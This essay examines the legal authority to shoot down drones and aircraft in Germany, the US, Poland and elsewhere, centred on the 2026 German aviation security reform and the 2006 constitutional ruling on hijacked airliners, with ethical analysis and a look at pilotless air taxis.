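The interior committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, heard six experts on 26 January 2026. Arnd Krummen of the police union GdP made the sharpest criticism recorded in the hearing's transcript, *Wortprotokoll der 22. Sitzung* (2026). He argued that drones over airports and public events are police matters, and that the bill would bring in the armed forces too early and cut out the ministry responsible for the police. He expected unclear responsibilities, possibly two parallel chains of command, and legal uncertainty for officers on the ground.

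Krummen also disputed the government's argument about speed. Germany had just set up a joint drone defence centre for the police and the armed forces, and he thought that sharing information there would remove the delay without changing who decides. He cited an operation in Munich in which the armed forces had successfully helped the police under the existing rules. That operation is some evidence that cooperation works, but it did not test how fast a minister could authorise weapons.

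The other police union, the DPolG, was less critical. Its representative, Manuel Ostermann, shared the constitutional concerns and called a military deployment "theoretical", but thought the government was moving in the right direction. He mainly objected that the Federal Police lacked powers of its own, including the power to act within a defined zone of airspace around airports before a drone reached the apron.

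By contrast, Simon Gauseweg, a legal scholar at the European University Viadrina, argued that an event under Article 35 must be comparable in scale to a civil war or a military attack, such as a drone attack on a nuclear power station or a dam. He welcomed in principle the power to shoot down drones in such cases, but expected it to have almost no practical effect because the constitutional hurdles are so high. He concluded that the reform either was symbolic or would blur the line between police and military work. In his view, the country should amend the constitution if it wanted the armed forces to play a substantial part, and otherwise it should equip the police.

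Gauseweg's threshold is stricter than the wording of the 2012 decision, which refers to catastrophe and does not require a comparison with civil war. But even on a looser reading, most incidents will fall below the threshold and remain the responsibility of the police, so how quickly the Ministry of Defence can act is irrelevant to them.

Heiko Stotz, who spoke for the soldiers' association, supported delegation because it would shorten the chain of command. He also warned against expecting much from it, since neither the armed forces nor the police had equipment across the country that could stop drones in time. Gerald Wissel, who represented commercial drone operators, said the authorities cannot currently distinguish a toy or a medical delivery from a drone that is about to do damage. The bill also did not make clear who was responsible for detecting drones, telling harmless ones from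 dangerous ones, or deciding that one was a threat.

None of this changed the text. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), the interior committee's report of 25 February, records that the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the far-right AfD voted for the bill, and the Greens and the Left against it. The Greens complained that it allowed the authorities to pass responsibility to one another if something went wrong. The Left considered § 15a unconstitutional and said that shooting down a drone loaded with chemical, biological or radioactive material would not remove the danger.

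The same report contains a resolution asking the government to examine whether operators of power stations, waterworks and similar sites should be allowed to stop drones themselves, since the security authorities may not arrive in time. According to the resolution, it is unclear how far the civil law of necessity already lets them do so. The AfD voted in favour but worried that private operators would make mistakes and then dispute who was liable.

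The new procedure is now in force. The Bundestag passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026, and on 6 March the Bundesrat, which represents the Länder, decided not to send it to mediation, according to the Bundesrat's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026). The preamble to a later regulation, the Bundesrat's *Verordnung zum Nationalen Luftsicherheitsprogramm (NLspV)* (2026), confirms that the act is dated 11 March 2026 and appears in the Federal Law Gazette.

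### The drone at Leipzig

In early August 2026, staff at Leipzig/Halle airport found a drone carrying military explosive near a Ukrainian Antonov transport aircraft. Camera footage showed that it had hit one of the wings, which usually contain fuel tanks. The explosive had not gone off, and investigators did not know why. Shortly afterwards another aircraft collided with a flying object that may have been a second drone. *Deutschland umgehend besser gegen Drohnen sichern*, a Green group motion by von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues, gives the fullest account among the parliamentary papers. It reports that DNA on the drone matched traces from a 2024 arson attack on a DHL aircraft, an attack attributed to Russia.

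Although this was an attack rather than a malfunction, it is the most serious case since the reform, and it tested a weakness that the reform did not address. The airport's sensors had not detected the drone, so allowing a lower rank to authorise a shot more quickly would have made no difference.

The Greens want parliament to give the whole task to the Federal Police, supported by the Länder and the armed forces in defined cases. They also want live tracking of low-altitude airspace, using ground sensors and a compulsory signal identifying each lawful aircraft. They argue that the federal government already has the constitutional powers for this. Making one police force responsible would remove much of officers' uncertainty about whom to call, at least in cases short of catastrophe. In a catastrophe, the armed forces would still need a cabinet decision under Article 35 to fire.

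The need for such a picture is growing. Von Notz and colleagues cite 166 reports of flying objects at German airports in the first half of 2026, 64 per cent more than a year earlier. Most of those objects did no harm, so an officer who could fire quickly but not tell them apart would mostly hit harmless ones.

### The United States

In the United States, criminal law rather than the constitution determines who may order an aircraft or drone destroyed. Section 32 of title 18 of the US Code makes destroying an aircraft a crime punishable by up to twenty years in prison, and federal authorities treat drones as aircraft. Jamming a drone's radio link or taking over its controls may also break communications and computer laws. The decision therefore belongs to whoever is exempt from these laws, and until December 2025 Congress had exempted only federal bodies.

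Section 124n of title 6 contains the exemption for the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General may authorise staff whose duties include protecting people, facilities or assets. Those staff may warn the drone's operator, disrupt or take over the control link, seize the drone or, if necessary, use reasonable force to disable, damage or destroy it. Section 130i of title 10 gives the Secretary of Defense a similar power to authorise soldiers and civilian staff to protect certain military sites, including those connected with nuclear weapons and missile defence.

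Under both sections, senior officials choose beforehand which sites to protect and which staff may act. A guard on duty then applies their instructions, without needing a cabinet member to approve each shot. In the German system, the senior decision comes after the emergency has begun. The American method is much faster at a protected site, but for a long time it gave no one clear authority anywhere else. A county sheriff who saw a runaway drone descending on a football crowd had to hope that federal agents were present, or rely on necessity as a defence in court.

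The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act, ended the federal monopoly by allowing state, local, tribal and territorial police, and prison authorities, to act against drones that pose a credible threat. Their officers must first complete federal training and may use only federally approved equipment. An interim final rule of 1 July 2026 governs how agencies use the new powers. Such a rule can take effect before the issuing agency has considered public comments, so the details may still change.

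The conditions address two risks of spreading the power so widely. Training should reduce officers' mistakes about what they are looking at, and the equipment list excludes devices that might disrupt aircraft navigation or emergency radio. The act does less to address a third risk, that several agencies with the power to fire may be working in the same airspace without telling one another.

In February 2026, according to members of Congress, the US military used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. The agencies involved said that the drone had seemed threatening and was flying in military airspace. Such mistakes will be even harder to avoid among thousands of local police forces than between two federal agencies working on the same stretch of border.

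### Seniority against speed

The best evidence for faster decisions comes from 11 September 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks found that Vice President Dick Cheney's authorisation to shoot down hijacked airliners reached the regional air defence commanders after the last of the four aircraft had crashed. The commanders were unsure what the order meant and did not pass it on to the fighter pilots over Washington and New York, although the country's leaders thought those pilots had permission to fire. Meanwhile, other fighters had taken off from a base near Washington with permission to fire that had come through the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command, and the president and vice president did not know about them.

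A senior decision-maker has advantages. Ministers answer to parliament and can lose their posts, they can consider consequences abroad, and they are less tempted than a crew in pursuit to continue just because they have started. An officer who has missed with two salvos may want to try a third, as the Palmdale crews did in 1956. Someone further away might have told them to stop. The German cabinet rule also makes using soldiers at home politically risky, so that it does not become routine.

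Requiring a senior official to give the order does not ensure that the official knows what the object is. In February 2023, American fighters shot down three unidentified objects over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron within three days, on the orders of President Joe Biden and, for the Yukon, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada. Biden said a few days later that the objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. The descriptions given to the leaders seem to have been wrong or too limited.

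The authority to order an aircraft or drone destroyed should depend on who could die. If people are aboard, a mistaken order kills them, so delay, though risky, is also a safeguard because it gives officials time to discover the mistake. If nobody is aboard, a mistaken order destroys property, and the remaining concern is the danger to people below and to other aircraft nearby. An officer who actually has a radar picture, a map of the ground and a line to air traffic control can judge both dangers much better than a minister in the capital.

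The case for delegating the decision to an officer is therefore strong for uncrewed aircraft, if senior officials set the terms in advance. They should specify what evidence of danger the officer needs, where firing is forbidden and which agencies the officer must notify before firing. They should also name one person per shift who holds the power, so that it is clear afterwards who gave the order, which it was not after Palmdale. A separate problem is that a person with seconds to act may in practice only confirm what a machine proposes.

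By this standard, the American scheme is sound in design but weak on coordination. The German reform is only partly sound. It delegates authority in regional cases, though the statute does not yet define how much, and leaves a drone that endangers two Länder to the cabinet, which cannot decide in time. Requiring a cabinet decision is a sensible protection against the misuse of soldiers, but there is little risk of such misuse in letting them destroy an empty drone that is falling out of control. An amendment to Article 35(3) could let a named minister or officer act against uncrewed aircraft only and require the cabinet to review the decision afterwards. Until then, police with the means to stop such a drone are the quickest lawful response.

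### Other countries

In France, Poland and the United Kingdom, services below ministerial level may act against drones, while the power to order a crewed aircraft shot down belongs, or once belonged, to a minister. In Japan, the same minister decides in both cases, but pilots have more freedom to fire at drones.

| Country | Crewed aircraft | Uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| France | The prime minister | State security services and the armed forces, which may jam or neutralise a drone |
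| Japan | The defence minister orders the response to a foreign intruder; pilots may fire only in self-defence or necessity | The same minister; since 2023 pilots may also fire to protect people on the ground or air traffic |
| Poland | The defence minister, for civil aircraft, until the Constitutional Tribunal struck the power down in 2008 | Police, border guards, soldiers and other uniformed services, in cases set by statute |
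| United Kingdom | The prime minister, or a designated minister if the prime minister is unavailable | Police, with a senior officer's authorisation to interfere with the drone or its radio link |

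## The German ruling on shooting down hijacked aircraft

Section 14(3) of Germany's Aviation Security Act let a single minister order the air force to shoot down an airliner carrying passengers. The provision had been in force for thirteen months when the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void on 15 February 2006 (case 1 BvR 357/05). The court held that parliament could not authorise anyone to shoot down an aircraft with innocent people aboard.

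### The provision

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 February 2006* (2006) recounts two events that Parliament had in mind. The first was the attack of 11 September 2001. The second took place in Frankfurt on 5 January 2003, when an armed man seized a small aircraft, circled the banking district and threatened to fly into the European Central Bank unless he could telephone the United States. The police cleared the city centre, and two fighter jets circled with him. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. He landed after being allowed to make the call.

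The act allowed the armed forces to fire at the aircraft only as a last step, after diversion, threats and warning shots. Even then, it had to be assumed from the circumstances that someone meant to use the aircraft against human lives, and nothing else could avert the danger. Only the defence minister, or a cabinet colleague standing in, could give the order.

The wording of § 14(3) did not distinguish between an aircraft carrying passengers and one carrying only hijackers. The Greens told the court that they had voted for it on the understanding that it would never apply to aircraft with passengers on board. Most of the Bundestag's other representatives at the hearing said that it did apply to them, at least in theory. Federal President Horst Köhler had doubts about the law but signed it.

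Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the provision, according to the German Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). The best known was Burkhard Hirsch, a former vice president of the Bundestag. Complainants must normally show that a law affects them directly. The six could show only that they flew often, but the judges thought it unreasonable to make them wait to bring a challenge until they were aboard a hijacked aircraft.

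### Two grounds for striking it down

The first ground was competence. The First Senate held that Article 35 of the Basic Law did not allow the use of military weapons, or a decision by one minister alone where several Länder were in danger. The plenary reversed the point about weapons in 2012. According to an analysis published by E-International Relations, competence takes up two thirds of the decision and would have been enough to annul the provision.

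The judges' second ground for striking down § 14(3) was human dignity. If parliament's lack of competence had been the only ground, a two-thirds majority could have brought the provision back by amending the constitution. But as Lepsius points out in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* (2006), Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that touches human dignity, so no majority can restore § 14(3).

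The dignity argument starts from a difference between two rights. Article 2(2) protects life but allows a statute to limit that protection, which is why German police may shoot a hostage-taker. Article 1(1) makes human dignity inviolable, so no statute may limit it. The Federal Constitutional Court read the two together, so that a statute may permit the state to kill only if the killing respects the dignity of the person killed. Under a test German lawyers call the object formula, the state violates a person's dignity when it treats them as a mere object, in a way that calls into question their standing as a person with rights. Müller, in *Identifying German Legal Approaches to Terror* (2018), traces this test to Immanuel Kant's rule that one must treat people as ends and never simply as means.

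The court then applied the formula to the passengers and crew of a hijacked aircraft, who cannot influence the hijackers or escape what the air force does. If the minister gives the order, the state alone decides whether they live, and they are "killed as a means to save others". The court held that both the hijackers and the state violate the passengers' dignity, rejecting the Bundestag's argument that only the hijackers do because the state merely reacts to them. The number of people in danger on the ground did not affect this reasoning.

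Commentators disagree about how far the court moved from its earlier case law, which had tied dignity closely to life since an abortion case of 1975. Lepsius thinks the court implicitly separated the two in 2006, because it rejected § 14(3) for treating passengers as things, not simply because they would die. He welcomes this, since it leaves parliament room to regulate other questions of life and death. Ladiges, in *Comment* (2007), replies that the court did not separate them. The judgment supports Ladiges, because the judges called life the vital basis of dignity and relied on the abortion case.

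### What pilots and cabin crew told the court

Vereinigung Cockpit, the German pilots' association, told the judges that it is often uncertain whether a serious incident is happening. An interceptor can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft, and its pilot gets only a vague view even in perfect weather. The hijackers' aims remain a matter of speculation until the end. A minister would therefore have to guess in order to decide in time, because waiting for established facts would probably take too long. The association concluded that the scheme could work only if the authorities overreacted from the start.

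According to the cabin crew union, UFO, information reaches the minister from the cabin crew, who may be acting under the hijackers' orders, through the cockpit and then the ground. Meanwhile, the situation aboard can change within seconds. Lepsius allows fifteen minutes to raise the alarm and another fifteen for fighters to reach the aircraft, which could cross Germany in about an hour. Aircraft also lose radio contact so often that lost contact is very weak evidence of a hijacking.

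The court accepted this evidence but did not rest the ruling on it. It found the deliberate killing of innocent people under a statute inconceivable, "especially when such uncertainties exist", which implies that certainty would not have saved the provision. Müller, by contrast, thinks the law should permit a shootdown when a crash is absolutely certain and imminent, though he considers shootdowns generally unlawful because they rest on assumptions. If the pilots are right, that exception would hardly ever apply. By the time an airliner's target is beyond doubt, the aircraft is probably seconds away, and its wreckage may fall on the same streets.

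### Five defences of the power

The court rejected five arguments for § 14(3). The federal government had put forward several of them itself.

It had argued, for example, that people who fly must be aware of the danger to aviation and expose themselves to it. That comes close to saying that by boarding they consent to a shootdown. The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction", and they were surely right about what passengers think. A better version of the argument is based on what people would agree to. Someone who does not know whether she will one day be in a hijacked aircraft or in the tower it is aimed at has a selfish reason to want officials to be able to fire, since this lowers her overall risk of being killed. The court did not address this version. It depends on officials being right most of the time, because her risk would rise if they shot down several airliners with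 broken radios for every real attack. Even if the rule would benefit her, she has not actually agreed to it, and a frequent flyer who lives in a village might sensibly refuse.

The second defence was that the passengers are doomed anyway. The court replied that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and that officials can rarely know that rescue is impossible. The point about rescue is convincing. The fourth aircraft hijacked on 11 September crashed short of any target, possibly because its passengers fought back, and the man over Frankfurt landed when he got his telephone call. The principle is harder to defend if officials do know that the passengers will die. Crooked Timber's *Kant and shooting down hijacked airliners* complains that the court's Kantian supporters forbid the shot even when the passengers have only minutes to live and many people below could be saved.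 Equal respect for every life does not obviously require the state to let the people on the ground die as well.

Müller defends the court's rule by arguing that if a short life expectancy weakened the right to life, a hospital could discharge the dying to make room for patients with better prospects. He also notes that a person's last minutes may be especially valuable, for prayer or a telephone call. The hospital comparison is not exact, because no single event would kill both the dying patient and the others. A legislature could write an exception only for cases where one event would kill both groups, without ranking lives by length. But an official would still have to judge that such a case had arisen, and would face all the doubts that the pilots described.

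The third defence was that the passengers have become part of the weapon. The government used almost those words, adding that the people aboard were "inseparably linked" with it. The judges saw this as a blatant denial that the victims were human beings. The government's lawyers could fairly answer that they meant no insult, only that nobody can stop the aircraft without hitting the people in it. But that does not give the passengers less protection than others have. On Judith Thomson's view, you may kill a man who is falling towards you because his own body endangers you. The passengers endanger nobody, since the aircraft would do the same damage with empty seats. They are bystanders inside the threat, like the person in Michael Otsuka's trolley.

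The fourth defence was that citizens owe the community a sacrifice when its existence is at stake. The court did not decide whether this duty exists. It said only that § 14(3) was not about attacks aimed at destroying the state, because the provision also covered ordinary criminals and mentally unstable people, and even political hijackers do not threaten the state's survival.

This is the weakest of the five replies. If dignity is inviolable, it is hard to see why the state's survival should matter when the survival of thousands of people does not. Ladiges found a similar gap in the court's remark that it was ruling on deployments outside a state of war. If the air force may kill innocent passengers in wartime, dignity has less protection in war than in peace, and if it may not, the country can hardly defend itself. Müller notes that the court had accepted in 1987 that the right to life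 does not rule out civilian deaths in a lawful defensive war, and those civilians are as innocent and helpless as the passengers.

### The duty to the people on the ground

The fifth and most serious defence is that the state must protect life, including the lives of the office workers in the tower. The court agreed that this duty exists and that in rare cases only one means may satisfy it. But it held that the state may use only constitutional means, so the duty cannot justify killing the passengers. Lepsius found it remarkable that the judges said so little about a duty they had themselves created, in a case so well suited to it.

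The reply assumes what the other side disputes. One could equally start with the office workers, say that the state sacrifices them by holding its fire, and conclude that sparing the passengers is the unconstitutional means. Beltran de Felipe and Rodriguez de Santiago (2007), in *Shooting Down Hijacked Airplanes?*, observe that the court made dignity absolute and so barred parliament and government from weighing one group against the other. The criminal lawyer Tatjana Hörnle argues in *Hijacked Airplanes* (2007) that they must do so. In her view, a private person who shot down the aircraft would do wrong, though the law should excuse him. State officials are in a different position because the passengers have a right not to be killed by the state and the people below have a right to its protection. She thinks that no theory of rights can settle this conflict, so officials may save the greater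 number.

Müller doubts that the two rights are equal. The Basic Law expressly protects people against the state, while the courts developed the right to protection later to strengthen that guarantee. The state also interferes more directly with someone it kills than with someone it fails to save. But he treats this ranking as a starting point that the facts of a case can change.

Ladiges adds a practical objection. If attackers know that the state may not fire on an aircraft carrying passengers, they have a reason to ensure that passengers are aboard. According to a University of Kent blog, the defence lawyer in the film of *Terror*, a courtroom play about such a shootdown, makes the same argument and calls the ruling an invitation to terrorists. The worry is fair, but there is little evidence for it. The hijackers of 2001 chose passenger aircraft in a country whose president could order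 such aircraft shot down. The threat of being shot down does not easily deter people who already intend to die in a crash, though a lower chance of success might deter some of them.

### Killing as a means and killing as a side effect

Philosophers had studied this kind of choice long before 2001. In a 1967 article on abortion, Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one. Foot compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people think the judge may not do this, although the numbers are the same.

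One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that you may sometimes cause a harm that you foresee but do not intend, if the good you achieve is great enough, but that you may not cause the same harm as your end or your means. The judge needs the innocent man's death to satisfy the mob, whereas the driver does not need the worker to die and would be glad if he jumped clear.

Müller applies this test to the airliner by comparing it with Thomson's later case, in which someone could push a fat man off a bridge to stop a trolley. The rescuer needs the man's body to stop the trolley, but the fighter pilot's missile would save the people on the ground just as well if the cabin were empty. Müller concludes that the passengers' deaths are a side effect, that the court was wrong to say the state uses the passengers as a means, and that a shootdown therefore does not always violate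 dignity.

He is right about the word "means", but the objection proves less than it seems to. Foot saw that people can abuse the distinction between means and side effects. She imagined potholers trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. If they blow him up, they can hardly claim they intended only to clear the exit. The airliner is a less extreme case, since the passengers are not themselves the obstacle. Still, a pilot relies on a very fine distinction if he fires a missile into an occupied cabin and says he was aiming only at the aircraft.

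The object formula is also wider than Kant's rule about means. The court objected that the state would decide alone whether helpless people live, which applies even if their deaths are a side effect. But so wide a formula has no clear limit. Sorgner, in *Kant, Nietzsche and the Moral Prohibition of Treating a Person*, notes that German law has forbidden peep shows on the same Kantian grounds, even when the dancer wants the work. He considers that rule as questionable as a ban on shooting down an aircraft bound for a nuclear power station.

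Foot preferred another explanation, which supports the ruling better than the court's language does. She distinguished negative duties, such as not killing, from positive duties, such as giving aid, and thought negative duties were generally stricter. The tram driver will kill someone whatever he does, so he should kill as few as possible. The judge must choose between killing one man and failing to save five, and he may not kill. A defence minister is in the judge's position, because the state kills the passengers if the minister gives the order to shoot, while the hijackers kill everyone if the minister does not.

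Thomson challenged this account in 1985 by giving the choice to a passer-by standing at a switch. He too must choose between killing one person and failing to save five, yet most people think he may turn the trolley. She argued then that he may do so because he only redirects an existing danger. (In 2008 she changed her mind and concluded that he may not.) Even on her earlier view, firing a missile at an airliner differs from turning the trolley because it exposes the passengers to a new danger instead of redirecting the existing one. Forcing the aircraft off course and away from a city is much closer to turning the trolley, and German law still permits it.

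The prohibition is therefore better supported than the court's reason for it. A state that kills innocent people to stop others from being killed breaks its duty not to kill, which is stricter than its duty to prevent killing, and it nearly always acts on poor information. Neither point makes the prohibition absolute. A philosopher who accepts Foot's distinction can still think that the duty not to kill gives way when enough lives are at stake.

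### What the court would have allowed

The court held that neither human dignity nor the right to life bars the state from using force against an aircraft that is unmanned or carries only people who intend to use it as a weapon against people on the ground. When the state fires on an attacker, it treats him as a responsible person by holding him to the consequences of his own decision. The court also found such force proportionate, as long as officials take account of the danger from debris.

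This permission existed only in principle. Parliament had lacked the competence to enact § 14(3), so the provision was void even for empty aircraft. Lepsius wrote that the state may shoot down an aircraft with only terrorists on board. Ladiges corrected him, noting that no authority could lawfully do so at the time, because the police had no suitable weapons and the air force was not allowed to use its own. The 2012 decision lifted the bar on military weapons. But the new § 15a covers only uncrewed aircraft, so the 2026 reform did not restore the power to shoot down an airliner with only attackers on board.

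The second category also has unclear cases. The court's reasoning depends on "self-determined conduct", but the man over Frankfurt, whose flight helped to bring about the law, was mentally confused. He resembles Thomson's drugged driver more than a terrorist. In August 2018 an airline ground worker stole an empty turboprop near Seattle and flew it for over an hour, with two F-15s sent to intercept him, before he crashed on a small island and died. He gave no sign of wanting to kill anyone else. If he had turned towards the city, the court's approach would probably have allowed the fighters to fire, because any remaining doubt counts against the person who created the situation. That rule is easier to accept when the person is reckless than when they are ill.

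### Acting without a statute

The judges expressly left open how criminal law should treat someone who shoots down a passenger aircraft anyway. They decided only that parliament may not declare the act lawful in advance. Lepsius describes the decision as denying parliament the right to make tragic choices.

Dorf on Law's *Defending the Indefensible* (2006) uses this to defend the judgment. It argues that the state's duty to protect gives officials the power to bring down an aircraft in dire circumstances. But it holds that no statute should say so, because officials could then rely on the statute instead of facing their own consciences, and the exceptional would come to seem normal.

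This argument has some merit, but it fits poorly with the Basic Law. Article 2(2) allows the state to interfere with the right to life only on the basis of a statute, so an unwritten power to kill would have less constitutional support than the written one that the court struck down. It would also place the heaviest burden on the pilot, who is the wrong person to carry it. The German Armed Forces Association told the court that even § 14(3) left soldiers torn between obeying an order and following their own moral judgement, with no reliable protection from prosecution abroad. Without any statute, a pilot would have to make that choice with even less legal guidance.

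### Poland and the United States

Poland adopted a similar power in July 2004, as Article 122a of its Aviation Law. *Glosa do wyroku Trybunału Konstytucyjnego z dnia 30 września 2008 r* (Mieczychowska, 2023) describes it as a reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The First President of the Supreme Court challenged the provision, and five judges of the Constitutional Tribunal struck it down without dissent (*Wyrok z 30 września 2008 r., K 44/07*, 2008).

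The Polish provision was much looser than the German one. Under it, a civil aircraft could be destroyed when state security required it and the air defence command found that someone was using the aircraft unlawfully, in particular for a terrorist attack. The Tribunal pointed out that unlawful use could include smuggling. This vagueness was enough to annul the article, but the judges considered life and dignity the central issue. They held that the state may limit the right to life only to save other lives, not to protect property or health. They also doubted that the power would work, since calculations of flight and reaction times showed that on most approaches to Polish airports there would be no time to make a proper decision and carry it out.

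The two courts largely agree on dignity. The Tribunal rejected the arguments from consent and from the "single weapon", and said that shooting down an aircraft carrying only attackers would raise less serious doubts. It also made two points that the German judges did not. First, the danger to people on the ground is always hypothetical to some degree, while a shootdown means practically certain death for those aboard. Second, passengers fall into hijackers' hands partly because the state has failed to protect them, so the state is partly responsible for their plight.

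The Tribunal was also stricter about emergencies. The German court confined its ruling to deployments outside war, whereas the Polish constitution forbids limits on dignity and the protection of life even under martial law. Yet the Tribunal was more open about what an official might do without Article 122a. According to *Trybunał Konstytucyjny a terroryzm*, a Polish commentary, it noted that an official could still rely on necessity if passengers were aboard, and on self-defence if only attackers were.

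Another commentary on the judgment, *Shooting down a renegade type plane and respecting basic human rights*, concludes that the state may not decide whether citizens on the ground or citizens aboard survive. But once a fighter is in position to shoot, the state also decides this by holding fire. The argument must therefore rest on the claim that killing is worse than failing to save, which is also Foot's point.

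The United States, unlike Germany and Poland, allows the government to shoot down a hijacked airliner. Müller reports general agreement that the president may order this as commander-in-chief, and Cheney's order on 11 September 2001 relied on that authority. The United States allows it even though American courts read their constitution as protecting people from the government and mostly deny that it obliges the government to protect anyone, while German courts recognise a duty to protect. The American power rests on military command, and the US constitution has no clause that forbids weighing human dignity against other interests. However, no American statute sets out a sequence of milder measures as § 14 did, so passengers depend on military orders that Congress and the public did not debate.

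### The votes on *Terror*

The German public has been able to give its own verdict on such a case through *Terror*, a play by the lawyer and novelist Ferdinand von Schirach. In the play, an air force major stands trial for shooting down a hijacked airliner against orders. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Shooting down a hijacked plane to prevent worse*, 164 people died aboard, and the aircraft was heading for a stadium with 70,000 people in it. The audience votes on whether the major is guilty, and the actors perform the matching ending.

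On 17 October 2016, German, Austrian and Swiss television showed a film of the play and let viewers vote. In Germany 6.88 million people watched, more than a fifth of the television audience that evening, according to the blog post *Freispruch! (Not guilty!)* (2016). About 87 per cent of the German votes were to acquit the major, and the Austrian and Swiss results were close to that. The margin was much narrower in theatres, where roughly six in ten of several hundred thousand votes were for acquittal.

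These figures are weak evidence of what the public thinks, because nobody drew a sample. The television voters were viewers who chose to take part, and 6.88 million is the number of viewers, not voters. The gap between the theatre and television results suggests that the setting, the actors or the kind of person who attends can shift the result by more than twenty points even when the story is the same.

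The voters also answered a different question from the one before the court. They could only convict a man of murder or acquit him. Someone could agree fully with the judgment, think that no statute should permit the shot, and still not want the major imprisoned. A panel discussion after the German broadcast showed how easily people treat the two questions as one. The former interior minister Gerhart Baum argued for guilt in defence of the constitution, while a former defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, and a fighter jet expert argued for acquittal.

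Von Schirach also removed most of the doubt that the pilots' association had described. His audience knows where the aircraft is going and how many people are in the stadium. But he left one doubt by having the prosecutor ask why nobody evacuated the stadium when there was time. Some of those who voted to convict may have thought that the major fired before the state had tried everything else.

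## Machines that carry passengers but no pilot

In 2006 the German Federal Constitutional Court accepted force against an unmanned aircraft but rejected it against an aircraft with innocent people aboard. A pilotless air taxi carrying passengers may fit both descriptions. An airliner whose crew has passed out poses a related problem, because its pilots are aboard but not flying it.

### Pilotless passenger flights in 2026

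The Chinese company EHang builds the EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft that takes off vertically and flies by computer while staff monitor it from the ground. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) reports that EHang had completed more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei by September. Its joint venture there has held an operating certificate from China's aviation authority since 2025.

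That certificate did not allow the venture to sell tickets to the public. 吴 (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, reports that the Hefei service was still a trial in mid-July and that final approval had been delayed. EHang's chief executive blamed the delay on regulators' caution after a serious accident in late June involving a light aircraft with a human pilot. Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) describes slower approvals across low-altitude aviation since the accident.

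Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) reports nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries for the EH216-S. The total does not separate flights with passengers from empty ones, so it is a poor measure of how often people fly this way. According to 吴, EHang is also developing a cargo version on the same platform. An observer on the ground may be unable to tell the two versions apart.

### What "unmanned" means

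Under EU law, an aircraft flying without a pilot on board is unmanned even if it carries passengers. *FAQ n.116448*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), gives the definition in Article 3(30) of Regulation 2018/1139, which covers any aircraft that operates, or is designed to operate, autonomously or by remote control "without a pilot on board". The strictest of the three categories in the EU's 2019 drone rules includes flights carrying people, so the legislators knew that some unmanned aircraft would have people inside.

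German usage is less settled. In *Testbetrieb für Passagierflüge in geringer Flughöhe tritt in Hefei in eine entscheidende*, 陈 (2026) calls the EH216-S *unbemannt* and says in the same phrase that it transports people, although the word suggests to most readers that nobody is aboard. Germany's aviation act, the *Luftverkehrsgesetz* (Gesetze im Internet), counts unmanned flying devices as aircraft unless people fly them for sport or leisure, but the clause does not mention passengers.

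In an earlier bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung nationaler Regelungen an die Durchführungsverordnung (EU) 2019/947* (2021), the government said that the EU's German term, *unbemanntes Luftfahrzeug*, matched the existing national terms in content. For most national rules, it chose a different umbrella term, *unbemanntes Fluggerät*. The 2026 power to fire on drones, § 15a of the Aviation Security Act, uses the EU's term.

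### Whether § 15a covers an air taxi

Read literally, § 15a therefore covers an air taxi carrying two people. The section contains no definition of its own, and the Bundestag committee's report on the bill does not mention passenger aircraft.

A court would almost certainly read § 15a more narrowly, as excluding any aircraft with people on board. The German government's bill puts "Drohnen" (drones) in brackets after the term and describes the new power as an extension within constitutional limits. The Federal Constitutional Court set those limits in its 2006 judgment, and it plainly meant an empty aircraft when it approved force against an unmanned one. An older official translation of the judgment says "pilotless aircraft", which would include a full air taxi, but the same passage rules out shooting down passengers who had no influence on the incident. Where the wording permits, German courts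 also prefer a reading that keeps a statute constitutional.

The dignity argument applies at least as strongly to air taxi passengers as to hostages. They cannot steer, and they did nothing to cause the fault. With no hijacker to share the blame, the state alone would be responsible for their deaths if it fired. The idea that they consented by boarding is no more realistic than it was for airline passengers. They also have a better chance than hostages of surviving if the state does not fire, because a faulty air taxi might still land itself or recover its link.

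However, the narrow reading would also prevent the armed forces from relying on § 15a to jam an occupied air taxi, even one designed to land safely when it loses its link. The section covers jammers as well as weapons, and the government regards jamming as going beyond the older powers to divert or warn an aircraft. Those powers remain, but warning shots are useless against a machine whose passengers have no controls. Parliament could solve this by allowing weapons only against aircraft with no one aboard, and allowing electronic measures against any pilotless aircraft if the measures are likely to bring it down safely.

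An officer would still have to know whether anyone was inside. The Federal Constitutional Court allowed doubt to count against the people controlling a suspicious aircraft only where there were "no indications that uninvolved people are on board". An aircraft model built to carry passengers is such an indication. Because § 15a skips the usual stage of checking and warning, there may be nobody close enough to see inside. Officers should therefore treat an air taxi as occupied until the operator confirms that it is empty, and regulators could require operators to transmit that information throughout the flight.

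For now, the gap is narrow in practice. An EH216-S weighs well under a tonne and can fly for less than half an hour, so it could rarely cause the catastrophe that German law requires before the military may use force. Larger pilotless aircraft would make the question more pressing.

### Aircraft with an unconscious crew

When an aircraft loses cabin pressure at altitude, the people aboard may pass out within about a minute while the autopilot keeps flying. The aircraft is still legally crewed, but because nobody aboard can respond, it looks much like a runaway drone to people on the ground.

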